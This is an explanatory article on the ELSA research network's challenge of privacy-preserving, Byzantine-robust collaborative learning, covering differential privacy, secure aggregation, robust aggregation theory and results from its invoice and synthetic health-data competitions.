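# Privacy-preserving and robust collaborative learning: the ELSA grand challenge

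## What the grand challenge asks for

Privacy-preserving and robust collaborative learning is machine learning research on how several parties can train a model together using data that they cannot or will not share. Such training can reveal the data, and a single bad party can spoil the model for everyone else. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network that the European Union funded from September 2022 to August 2026, made this problem one of its three "grand challenges". Several unrelated projects and a 2023 cryptographic protocol are also called ELSA.

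### The network and its agenda

ELSA began with a 2021 call for proposals, HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01, in the EU's research programme Horizon Europe. According to *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the call's entry in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, the Commission wanted AI researchers to work with security and safety engineers on systems that are safe and secure by design. It named technical robustness, "privacy preserving techniques and infrastructures", and human oversight as topics. It expected the work to reach level 4 or 5 on the EU's nine-level technology readiness scale, which means validation in a laboratory or a relevant environment, well short of a product. Ideal-ist, which supports applicants for EU digital research money, counted only two proposals for an indicative €9 million.

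The winning consortium had 26 founding members and grew out of ELLIS, a European association of machine learning laboratories. Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated it. *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, on Finland's public research portal Research.fi, lists an EU grant of €7,434,059, including €3,430,875 for CISPA. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) reports that the United Kingdom and Switzerland added about €2.5 million for their own institutions. Funding was due to end in August 2025, but the Commission extended it by twelve months, according to Engel's *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (2025). Fifteen more institutions then joined, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*. Engel also reported that more than 220 papers had acknowledged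 ELSA by June 2025, but that count covers all three grand challenges and so doesn't measure progress on this one.

The Commission had asked for privacy techniques, and the consortium had the idea of combining them with robustness in a single problem. Its proposal summary on CORDIS has the title "Private and robust collaborative learning at scale". A year into the project, this had become "Robust Private Collaborative Learning", chapter 6 of ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023). The agenda draws on a privacy report whose lead author was Antti Honkela, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki.

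### Training together without pooling data

Suppose five hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will need to come back within a month, but they may not share their records with each other. In federated learning, a server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital works out how to change the model's parameters to fit its own patients better. It keeps its records and sends back only that change, called an update. The server averages the five updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

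The updates can still reveal patients' records. Suppose the model predicts a patient's outcome y by multiplying their record x by weights w and adding a constant b, so that its error is r = w·x + b − y. With the loss ½r², the gradient (the slope of the loss, from which the hospital computes its update) is r·x for the weights and r for the constant. If the hospital sends the gradient for a single patient and r is not zero, the server can divide the first by the second to recover x exactly. The first layer of a neural network has the same structure. Averaging over many patients makes individual records harder to recover, but ELSA warned that attackers have still inferred a lot from shared updates. The finished model is also a risk. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to it tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

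Differential privacy puts a limit on all such attacks at once. It is a property of a randomised procedure M, here the whole training run. Take any two data sets D and D′ of which one contains one patient more than the other. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) caps how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, an attacker who wrongly names 1% of outsiders as members of the training data can correctly name at most 2.7% of the real members at ε = 1. At ε = 8 that limit rises to nearly 100%, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, though real attacks may identify far fewer members.

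Training usually meets the definition by clipping gradients and adding noise. The hospital computes the gradient g separately for each patient and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖g‖). This shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so that no patient can move the total by more than C. The hospital then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model. Each further round of training weakens the privacy guarantee.

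The guarantee hides one protected unit, which is whatever the two data sets differ in. If the unit is one visit and a patient made twenty, that patient's ε may be twenty times the stated one. Making a whole hospital the unit would give a far stronger guarantee but would need far more noise. ELSA had to consider which unit to protect when companies train a model on their invoices, a problem that later became the subject of an open competition. Hiding one document is probably too weak there, while hiding everything from one huge provider might make learning very difficult.

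The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the hospitals trust the server, it can add noise once, to the total. If they don't, each hospital can add enough noise to protect its own patients before sending anything, which is called local differential privacy. The total then contains noise from every hospital. With n hospitals, the standard deviation of that noise is about √n times as large as when the server adds it, or about ten times as large for a hundred hospitals. ELSA therefore described the local model as strong on privacy but poor on utility, meaning the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

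Secure aggregation can avoid that choice. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say three hospitals have the updates 3, 5 and 10, and their pairwise secrets are 40, 7 and 25. They send 50, −10 and −22. None of these numbers reveals a hospital's update on its own, but they add up to 18, the true total. Since the server sees only the sum, each hospital can add a small share of the noise and rely on the others for the rest. In principle, the accuracy then comes close to what a trusted server would achieve. How close it comes was one of the open problems in the ELSA agenda, partly because secure aggregation works on a finite range of numbers, which ordinary Gaussian noise does not fit.

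### Why robustness and privacy conflict

So far we have assumed that every hospital follows the rules. A Byzantine participant may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. ELSA chose this threat model because it doesn't limit how far an adversary may alter, or "poison", its contribution. Clipping alone gives no protection, since a dishonest hospital can skip it.

In a model with one parameter, four honest hospitals might send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 while a fifth sends 100. The average is 20.8, which ruins the model, whereas the median is 1.1. The median is a simple case of robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the damage a minority can do.

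The agenda's main claim is that this sort of defence is fairly easy when the participants have similar data, they all want the same model, and privacy is not a concern. It gets harder the more these conditions fail, and ELSA singled out settings where several fail at once as the important area for research.

Differences in data become a problem when the fifth hospital is an honest children's hospital whose update is −2. The median of the five is now 1.0, and the children have hardly any influence on the model. The server cannot tell from the numbers whether −2 comes from unusual patients or from a saboteur, and a looser rule that accepted −2 from the children's hospital would also accept it from a saboteur. The more the honest hospitals differ (their heterogeneity), the easier it is for an attacker to pass as one of them.

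Real groups may also lack the convenience of a shared task. ELSA used this point to distinguish its challenge from ordinary federated learning, which typically has one organiser and produces one model. "Collaborative learning" involves more equal parties, who may have different goals. The children's hospital, for example, may want a model for children. The server then has no single target against which to judge an update.

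Privacy also makes it harder to defend against bad updates because, under secure aggregation, the server in the first example receives only the sum, 104.2. It cannot work out a median from that or see which hospital sent the 100. ELSA was right to say that "many" robust rules, rather than all, are incompatible with secure aggregation, because partial workarounds exist. Hospitals can attach a cryptographic proof that their update is no longer than some limit, which limits the damage but does not stop an update of ordinary size that points the wrong way. They can also compute the median itself under encryption, which takes much more computation. Or they can give up secure aggregation and let the server see individual updates, but then they must either trust the server or go back to adding noise locally, which spreads out the honest updates and makes an attacker's update harder to detect. Theorists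 have since put a bound on the resulting error.

In the agenda's robotics example, robots in private homes could learn from one another's camera data, with noise added to protect the residents' privacy. But the noise can also make the robots' behaviour less accurate, which is a safety problem when they work next to people. ELSA concluded that developers cannot just run a privacy-preserving method and a robust method together.

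### The rest of the research programme

ELSA grouped its open problems into three research challenges. The conflict above falls under robust learning with heterogeneous data. That challenge also covers online learning, where participants make predictions on a stream of incoming data and exchange feedback only with their neighbours. Performance is measured by regret, the gap between a participant's accumulated losses and those of the best fixed model in hindsight. For ELSA, the fundamental question was how much regret a given level of privacy makes unavoidable.

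Another challenge covers privacy, utility and incentives. A hospital that dislikes the terms can leave, so the others may have to compensate it for its loss of privacy, which requires knowing what its data are worth. One candidate measure is the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a participant brings to the result across all the orders in which the group could have assembled. Estimating it usually involves comparing models with and without each hospital's contribution, which secure aggregation also makes harder. ELSA also suggested that "privacy without noise" might be possible, using the randomness already present in training or pruning the model. These methods might preserve more accuracy, but without a proven guarantee they offer only resistance to the attacks people have tried.

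The remaining challenge is the amount of communication and computation required, which the original title covered with the words "at scale". On most distributed systems, sending data between machines is far slower than computing on one of them. A model with a billion parameters at four bytes each takes up 4 gigabytes, so if five hospitals each download and upload it a hundred times, they move 4 terabytes. Researchers already had ways to compress this traffic in 2023, but in ELSA's judgement they lacked a way to combine them with privacy, robustness and models fitted to each participant.

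### How to tell whether a method is better

Any private method can trade privacy for accuracy, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the privacy level. ELSA proposed to fix the privacy level and compare utility. This makes sense if privacy is a hard legal requirement, as it may be, though one could also fix utility and compare privacy.

The agenda requires a mathematical proof of the privacy level because differential privacy must hold for all pairs of neighbouring data sets, which are far too many to test. However, the proof covers the algorithm on paper, and the program may differ from it because of a bug or because computers round real numbers. ELSA therefore wanted attacks as well. The proof gives an upper limit on what can leak, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. An attack can expose a false privacy claim, but a failed attack does not show that the claim is true.

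The suggested format was a contest in which blue teams submit protected methods and red teams try to break them. ELSA conceded that the strongest attackers would watch the messages during training, or take part in it, and that this is hard to organise because of the volume of data. Attacking only the finished model is much easier to organise, but it doesn't test what a curious server can learn from the updates, which is the risk that sets federated learning apart. A larger gap is in the chapter's section on benchmarks, which covers only privacy and utility. Robustness is half of the challenge, but the section includes no measure of how much harm a Byzantine participant can do.

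### The shift towards pre-trained models

The emphasis shifted early towards foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that developers train once on huge data sets and then adapt to many uses. Honkela led the workshop on privacy-preserving collaborative learning at the network's first general assembly in September 2023, and Jahke (2023) reported in *First year anniversary* that the discussion centred on these models. In its first periodic report, covering the period to February 2024 and published in CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the consortium wrote that changes in the wider research environment had led it to take up privacy in foundation models and private synthetic data.

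A hospital that starts from a public pre-trained model needs to learn much less from its own patients' data, and ELSA cited large gains in accuracy from fine-tuning such models under differential privacy. As of 2023, very large models trained privately from scratch had not reached acceptable accuracy. However, if the public training data already contain the test cases, a private method will look better than it is. Hospitals could also share synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, without training a model together. But good synthetic data are hard to generate under strong privacy, and analysts who treat them as real can get biased results.

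Both themes are easier to pursue with one data holder than with five who distrust each other. In *ELSA*, a slide presentation about the network, Angelov picked out two papers on differential privacy as examples of its work, one on statistical inference from synthetic data and one on regression. Neither is about joint training or Byzantine participants. The slides give 2025 as the date for an update of the research agenda, which ELSA (2023) had promised to revise constantly. Neither a revised agenda nor a second periodic report seems to have come out, so the 2023 text remains the fullest public statement of the network's aims.

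## What has been proved about privacy and robustness together

Theorists have largely worked out how much privacy and robustness together reduce accuracy, though in a simpler setting than ELSA's, with one server, one shared model, and usually a loss function with a single lowest point. The extra drop in accuracy from combining the two can be small if the server uses the right aggregation rule. Differences between the honest participants' data can reduce accuracy far more.

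### What a robust rule must guarantee

In the earlier example, four honest hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and a fifth sends 100. A trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, gives 1.1, the same as the median. If the attacker sends −100 instead, both rules give 1.0. No number the attacker sends can move either result outside the range from 1.0 to 1.1.

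The attacker can still shift the result by 0.05, and it could do more damage if the honest updates lay further apart. A useful guarantee therefore has to compare the error with the spread of the honest updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, require that for every group S of n − f out of n updates, where f is the largest number of Byzantine participants, the output F satisfies

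‖F − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(Σ_S)

Here ḡ_S is the group's average and Σ_S is its covariance matrix. The largest eigenvalue of Σ_S, λ_max, is the variance of the updates along the direction in which they differ most. The condition must hold for every group of that size because the server can't identify the honest one. A smaller κ means a more robust rule.

Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) meets this condition. It considers every group of n − f updates and returns the average of the group with the smallest λ_max. When the attacker sends 100, every group that includes it has a very large variance, so SMEA returns exactly the honest average of 1.05. If the attacker instead sends 1.25, the group 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.25 has a smaller variance than the honest group, so SMEA drops the honest 0.9 and returns about 1.14. The attacker changes the result, but only by staying close to the other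 updates. Allouah and colleagues proved that SMEA has κ = 4f/(n−f) · (1 + f/(n−2f))², which in this example keeps the error below 0.15 whatever the attacker sends.

With a single parameter, a median does about as well. The choice of rule matters more when the model is large and every participant adds privacy noise. If the noise has variance σ² in each of d parameters, its total variance is dσ². The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, and their known guarantees depend on that total. The variance along any one direction is only of the order of σ²(1 + d/n).

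### A lower bound with three terms

In the setting that Allouah and colleagues analysed, the server is honest-but-curious. Each of n participants holds m records, and up to f participants are Byzantine. The model has d parameters. Everything an honest participant sends must satisfy differential privacy at level ε, with one record as the protected unit. G measures heterogeneity: the squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average is at most G² on average. The training error is the amount by which the loss on the honest participants' data exceeds its minimum. On the worst possible data, and leaving out constants and logarithms, every algorithm has an error of at least

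d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)G²

The first term is the error due to privacy, which remains even if everyone is honest. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness. The last term is the error due to robustness alone, so it remains when there is no privacy requirement.

The proof of the last term makes the earlier problem of the children's hospital precise. Suppose 90 hospitals report +1 and ten report −1. If the ten are attackers, the honest average is 1. But the ten may be children's hospitals, with ten attackers among the 90 imitating the majority, and then the honest average is 70/90, or about 0.78. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so however much computing power it has, it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

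For the middle term, the proof fixes the data of every hospital but one. Any robust algorithm must then reveal a rough estimate of that hospital's average, and privacy limits how accurate that estimate can be.

### An algorithm that comes close

The same paper contains an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, that nearly reaches the lower bound. In each round, the server sends out the current model. Each honest participant draws a small random batch of its records, clips the gradient for each record, averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. It then updates its momentum, a running average of its noisy gradients, and sends it to the server. The server combines these running averages with SMEA and adjusts the model.

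The running average allows longer training without increasing the error from privacy noise. For a fixed ε, the variance of the noise in each round has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. But independent noise from different rounds partly cancels in a running average, and in the analysis its effect on the final error shrinks as 1/T, which offsets the growth in variance.

SMEA keeps the middle term small. After that balancing, the noise contributes a variance of about 1/(ε²m²) per parameter, and with SMEA this variance leads to an error of about (f/n)(1 + d/n)/(ε²m²). The part containing d is smaller than the error from privacy alone, because f is less than n. The other part is the middle term. The upper bound for a coordinate-wise median is weaker, because its middle term is multiplied by d.

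SAFE-DSHB matches the lower bound, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped and its gradient never changes abruptly. Regularised logistic regression has such a loss. Neural networks do not, and for them the paper proves only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. A model in that region may still be poor.

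SMEA is also far too slow when there are many participants. With 100 participants, of whom ten may be Byzantine, it would have to examine about 17 trillion subsets of them in every round. Allouah and colleagues tested it with seven participants, three of them attackers, on a 69-parameter model that detects phishing. Accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19.

### The bound in numbers

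Suppose 100 participants, up to ten of them Byzantine, hold a million records each and train a model with a million parameters. Let ε be 0.004 and G be 1.

| Term | Price of | Size |
|---|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | privacy | 0.0006 |
| (f/n)/(ε²m²) | both together | 0.000000006 |
| (f/n)G² | robustness | 0.1 |

Heterogeneity is the largest source of error, and combining privacy with robustness adds a negligible amount. For a coordinate-wise median, the middle term of the upper bound rises to about 0.006, ten times the error due to privacy, though the median may do better in practice than its upper bound.

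The combined theorem gives no bound for this example. It requires ε to be at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m+1))), which is 0.0048 here, so the example's value of 0.004 is allowed. But the theorem covers only algorithms with an error of at most (f+1)/(100(n−f)), or about 0.0012, and no algorithm can achieve that here. The separate proof for heterogeneity, which has no such cap, uses a constant of 1/16 and shows that the error must be at least 0.006. That minimum still holds, as does the upper bound for SAFE-DSHB.

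The constants also leave a huge gap between the upper and lower bounds. In the upper bound, the heterogeneity term is 960κG²/μ, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The loss in the lower bound has μ = 2. At that value the term is 270, while the proven minimum is 0.006. The formula shows how the error scales, but it can't predict the error of a particular model.

The paper's own experiments also use values of ε about 50 to 300 times larger than 0.004. At ε = 1, both privacy terms would shrink by a factor of 62,500. They grow again when participants have little data. With a thousand records each and ε = 1, the upper bound has a privacy term of 0.01, and the median's middle term rises to 0.1, as large as the heterogeneity term. The choice of aggregation rule therefore matters more for a group of small hospitals than for a group of large ones.

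### What changes if participants trust the server

If participants trust the server with their raw updates, it can apply a robust rule first and add noise once, to the result. Privacy and robustness can then help each other, according to two 2022 results that Allouah and colleagues cite, one by Georgiev and Hopkins and the other by Hopkins and colleagues. A robust result barely changes when one input does, so a little noise is enough to hide that input. Privacy also limits poisoning. If δ is zero, changing k protected units can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, an attacker who poisons five units can make a bad outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. Noise that participants add themselves doesn't give this protection, since a Byzantine participant can leave it out.

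The help isn't automatic, because the output of many robust rules can change a lot when a single input changes. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) blend each incoming message with the previous noisy result before the server applies the robust rule, so that no message carries much weight. Their method protects a participant's whole data set, and for strongly convex losses their upper and lower bounds match up to constants. Byzantine participants multiply the privacy term by only 1 + f/n, which is always less than 1.5.

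The privacy term is much larger than before, at about (1 + f/n)·dG²/(ε²(n−f)²), leaving out a logarithm. It no longer depends on the number of records per participant, so collecting more data at each hospital doesn't help in the worst case. With 100 participants, ten attackers, a million parameters and ε close to 1, the term is over 100 times G². With a million participants and the same share of attackers, it is about a millionth of G². On this bound, hiding whole participants looks feasible for a network of phones but not for a hundred hospitals training a large model.

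### Replacing trust with shared seeds

Hospitals may not want to trust a server that far. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) showed that a weaker assumption achieves much of the same benefit. Each pair of participants agrees once, over an encrypted channel, on a random seed that nobody else knows. In every round, both use the seed to generate the same Gaussian noise, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Each participant also adds a little independent noise.

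The noise in CAFCOR, unlike the secrets in secure aggregation, is only as strong as differential privacy requires, so the server can still look for outliers among the noisy updates.

CAFCOR also replaces SMEA with a much faster rule. The server starts by giving every update a weight of one. It then repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weights of those that contribute most to that variance, until the total weight falls below n − 2f. It keeps the weighted average from the step where the maximum variance was smallest. This takes at most 2f steps, and the proven κ is only 1.5 times that of SMEA.

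CAFCOR's privacy guarantee protects a participant's whole data set, even if every attacker gives its seeds to the server. For strongly convex losses, the error added by privacy is of the order of (f+1)d/(n²ε²), compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) for local noise. With 100 participants and five attackers, this error is thus six times that of a trusted server for CAFCOR and 100 times for local noise. The factor f + 1 appears because noise that an honest participant shares with an attacker may never cancel. If attackers make up a fixed share of the group, the advantage over local noise no longer grows with the size of the group. The analysis also assumes bounded heterogeneity and bounded gradients. Whether another algorithm could do better with the same seeds is an open question.

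The main experiments had 100 participants with similar data, who trained a network of 431,080 parameters to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). With five attackers who kept their seeds from the server, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on the digits and 72% on the clothing, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with local noise reached only about 30%. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, CAFCOR's accuracy on the digits fell by eight percentage points.

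Those results needed an ε of 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothing. The formal guarantee offers almost no protection even at ε = 8, so the results show that CAFCOR can get close to a trusted server at the same nominal ε, but not that it can do so with strong privacy. In a separate comparison of aggregation rules, Allouah and colleagues used a trusted server and an ε of 13.7 per record. When attackers flipped their labels, the new rule reached about 90% accuracy, while the best of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached just above 50%.

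### How noise affects performance on new data

The bounds so far concern the loss on the training data, but a model also has to work on new data. Its generalization error is the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Noise often reduces this error, because it stops a model from depending too heavily on individual records. But in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that under attack, adding more noise first increases the error and then reduces it.

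The proof covers SAFE-DSHB without momentum and assumes that attackers can read everything honest participants send. The attackers first use the updates to run a membership inference attack on a single record. They then send a harmful update that depends on the result, which makes the whole model depend on that record. Noise spreads out the honest updates, so SMEA lets larger harmful ones through, but it also makes the inference less reliable. While privacy is weak, the first effect is stronger, and the theoretical limit on the generalization error rises in proportion to the noise. Once privacy is strong enough, the attackers can no longer tell whether the record is in the training data, and the limit falls towards zero.

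The tests used seven participants with 200 records each, and one participant was usually an attacker. Generalization error rose and then fell on synthetic data and on MNIST, as the theory predicts for these convex problems. A neural network for small colour photographs showed a broadly similar pattern, though it was harder to interpret.

This result doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and robustness. A model that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on its training data and new data, so its generalization error is small. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy levels usually fall in the weak range, where adding noise makes matters worse.

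### Private online learning without a server

ELSA had asked how much regret privacy makes unavoidable in online learning among neighbours. *Multitask Online Learning* (Achddou, Cesa-Bianchi and Laforgue, 2023), which acknowledges the ELSA grant, gives a partial answer for honest participants whose tasks may differ. If N participants learn alone for T rounds in total, their combined regret is at most 2√(NT). If all of them can communicate and have the same task, it falls to the order of √T. To keep each round's loss private, participants send running totals of their gradients, with added noise that grows only logarithmically with time. This adds regret of the order of dK⁴N(ln T)²/ε, where d is the number of parameters and K is the size of the largest neighbourhood, including the participant itself. By this bound, sharing is no longer worthwhile when ε is below about dK⁴√(N/T). This threshold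 approaches zero slowly as T grows. With 30 participants, neighbourhoods of five, ten parameters and ε = 1, the bound favours sharing only after more than a billion rounds. The result limits the regret that privacy adds with this algorithm, but doesn't show how much regret every private algorithm must have.

### Assumptions and code

The privacy guarantees of SAFE-DSHB and CAFCOR don't depend on assumptions about the data, because clipping always limits each protected unit's influence. The accuracy proofs, however, assume that gradients never exceed the clipping limit, so that clipping changes nothing. If a hospital has unusual patients with large gradients, clipping can distort its update, and the proven error bound no longer applies. The server also needs a correct upper limit on the number of attackers, and an attacker who can register many fake participants may exceed it.

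Even when the assumptions hold, a proof covers only the algorithm it describes. Allouah and colleagues also tested a faster rule whose theory requires a limit on the spread of the honest updates. They didn't know that limit, so they set it to zero, which worked best. The difference between the proved and tested algorithms is larger in the online learning paper, where Achddou and colleagues ran their experiments with a variant that was easier to use but, as they acknowledge, hard to make differentially private. Their experiments therefore show the benefit of sharing without privacy protection, and the private algorithm covered by their proof was not tested.

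## What experiments and open competitions measured

In ELSA's invoice competition, differential privacy made the jointly trained models much less accurate. In its competition on synthetic patient data, attacks succeeded against some of the generators that lacked a formal privacy guarantee. Neither competition included participants who tried to poison a model, so the evidence on privacy and poisoning together comes from smaller experiments.

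### Training on invoices

Companies want software that can read the invoices they receive, but they may not want to share those invoices to train it. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) describes an ELSA-funded contest on this problem. The data set has 336,842 questions and answers about 37,669 documents from 6,574 providers, the companies that issued the invoices. The organisers divided the training data among ten simulated participants, each with invoices from different providers, so their data differed widely. All teams started from the same pre-trained model, which has about 250 million parameters and uses both the image of a page and its text.

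The score gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. It counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn the model's answer into the correct one, divides by the length of the longer answer, and subtracts the result from one. In the standard version, an answer that is wrong in half or more of its characters scores zero. An answer of 1,250.08 instead of 1,250.00 has one wrong character out of eight and scores 0.875, so a high average can include many wrong answers. The organisers' baseline scored 0.8676 on the validation data, but only 77% of its answers were exactly right.

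One track asked teams to reduce communication, with no privacy requirement. The baseline moved 44.65 GB between the server and the participants. Muhamed, Kuo and Smith won with 0.38 GB and a test score of 0.8566, against 0.8873 for the baseline. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. The team kept it fixed and added the product of two trained matrices, one 768 × 6 and the other 6 × 768, which together have 9,216 entries. They also trained a few other parts of the model, for a total of 3.4 million trained parameters instead of 250 million.

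The same team later reduced the traffic to 7.7 MB, partly by using only one participant per round. They also found that training for 16 passes over a single participant's invoices gave a validation score of about 0.83, above the track's minimum of 0.8242. The track is therefore weak evidence for the benefits of joint training.

The other track required differential privacy, with all documents from one provider as the protected unit. A provider's invoices share a name, a logo and an address, so if the guarantee covered only single documents, a model could still learn these details from the provider's other invoices. An attacker might then recover the name by giving the model an invoice with the name blanked out.

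In the baseline, each selected participant picked 50 of its providers at random and clipped one update per provider, rather than one gradient per record, before adding noise. Scores fell sharply at all three privacy levels:

| Entry | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.4832 | 0.5024 | 0.5132 |
| Runners-up (Fukami and colleagues) | 0.5724 | 0.6018 | 0.6033 |
| Winners (Ragul N and Kutum) | 0.5854 | 0.6121 | 0.6225 |

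The winners also used LoRA. Training fewer parameters makes the messages smaller and reduces the total noise. Clipping limits an update to length C however many parameters it has, but with d parameters the noise has a typical length of σC√d. Reducing d from 250 million to 3.4 million, as in the other track, makes the noise about one-ninth as long, while the limit on the useful signal stays the same. Smaller messages let the winners train for 30 rounds instead of five without sending more data.

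Even so, their 0.6225 at ε = 8 was far below the 0.8891 that the runners-up in the communication track reached without privacy, a large loss for a guarantee that offers almost no formal protection. Tobaben and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the choice of protected unit probably explains much of the gap. The baseline used about 100 providers in each round, so their clipped updates could add up to a length of at most 100C. Even with only 3.4 million parameters, the noise would have a length of about 1,800σC. Most of that noise points in directions that hardly affect the answers, so the model can still learn, but slowly, and each extra round weakens the privacy guarantee. Some of the gap also came from tuning. After the deadline, the runners-up in the privacy track changed their optimisation method and reached 0.5918 at ε = 1, which would have beaten the winners.

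Several organisers checked the privacy claims by reading the teams' proofs and code, but they did not rerun the training, so they could have missed a bug. They also ran no attacks, so the scores show how much a proven guarantee reduces performance, but not how much an attacker could learn from any of the models. The organisers planned a separate contest for 2025 in which teams would attack the trained models. The set-up was simpler than real invoicing because each provider's documents were all held by one participant. Real suppliers send invoices to many companies, and a guarantee for a supplier would have to cover all of them.

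### Attacks on synthetic patients

ELSA tested the sharing of synthetic records in the Health Privacy Challenge, which it ran in 2025 and 2026 at CAMDA, a conference on analyzing large biological data sets. ELLIS's *ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge* invited blue teams to generate synthetic gene expression data, which record how active each gene is in a patient's tissue. Red teams would then run membership inference attacks on the synthetic data.

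*Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators on 978 genes, using data from about 1,000 patients with breast cancer and about 5,000 patients with cancers of ten tissues. No red team made a valid submission in 2025, so the organisers used seven existing attacks. The paper measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

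The generator most vulnerable to attack was a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a neural network that learns to compress each patient's profile and rebuild it. The best attack on it had an AUC of 0.91. However, classifiers trained on its data recognised cancers in real patients almost as well as classifiers trained on real data. A much simpler generator, which fits a multivariate normal distribution to each type of cancer, produced equally useful data, and no attack on it had an AUC above 0.57.

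Attacks on two generators with a formal privacy guarantee at ε = 4 performed close to random guessing. The better of the two, DP-PGM, also produced fairly useful data. Classifiers trained on its output reached 85% of the F1 score of those trained on real data for breast cancer subtypes, and 91% for cancer types. (The F1 score balances false alarms against missed cases.) But the guarantee doesn't cover the step in which DP-PGM divided each gene's values into four ranges, using cut-offs computed from the real data without noise.

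Öztürk and colleagues also report the share of members that each attack identified while misclassifying 10% of non-members as members. Some of these figures conflict with the AUCs. They report shares of up to 72% for two generators with reported AUCs no higher than 0.57, but an attack that identifies 72% of members at that error rate must have an AUC of at least 0.65. The ranking of the moderate-risk generators is therefore uncertain.

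A low attack AUC doesn't show that a generator is private. *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Gene Expression Data Generation* (Kreuer, 2025) described an entry with "mechanisms for differential privacy" and reported AUCs close to 0.5. But the entry's noise multiplier σ was only 0.00001, and Öztürk and colleagues concluded that it had no formal privacy guarantee. A generator can also resist attacks because it has learned very little. Attacks on the CTGAN generator had AUCs near 0.5, but classifiers trained on its data to predict cancer type reached only 9% of the F1 score of those trained on real data.

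For the 2026 round, CAMDA asked red teams to attack the synthetic data from 2025, and this time its *Programme* listed three talks on attacks or privacy audits. In one of these projects, described in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the CVAE. They compared each patient's distance to the nearest synthetic record with the distance to the nearest of 824 real patients outside the training data. A patient who was unusually close to a synthetic record had probably been in the training data.

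Much of that distance reflects the type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces. Tucker and colleagues therefore removed the 100 directions in which the profiles varied most, leaving more of what was specific to each patient. On the larger data set, this raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90, and the attack identified 60% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Those results come from a single random split of the data. A different version of the attack identified 48% of members in a more thorough test.

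If δ is negligible, that 48% puts a rough lower limit on ε of ln 48, or about 3.9, because the attack flagged 48 times as large a share of members as of outsiders. An attack that does no better than guessing gives a limit of zero. The result doesn't violate a privacy guarantee, since the CVAE had none, and Tucker and colleagues left the private generators for later work.

The breast cancer data came without a separate reference group, and the improved method did not raise the AUC above 0.72 on that data. The risk from a release therefore depends partly on what other data an attacker can get, so it can grow after publication.

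The 2026 round also had a track for single-cell data. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh, 2026) tested a generator that alters the most variable genes in a real cell and normally copies the other genes unchanged. When the copied values were left in, an attack identified members perfectly. Replacing them with random draws around each gene's average reduced the attack's AUC to 0.74, and larger changes to the variable genes reduced it to 0.49. The study used only one attack method, so a better one might still succeed.

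### Errors from treating synthetic data as real

Synthetic data that is good enough for one analysis can be useless for another. DP-PGM counts how many patients fall into each of a gene's four ranges, both overall and by type of cancer. It then adds noise to these counts and generates data that match the noisy counts, but it never measures how two genes vary together. In the breast cancer data, some pairs of genes had a correlation above 0.5, but none did in DP-PGM's output. A biologist using that output to look for genes that work together could wrongly conclude that there were no strong links. CTGAN, by contrast, produced strong correlations that were absent from the real data.

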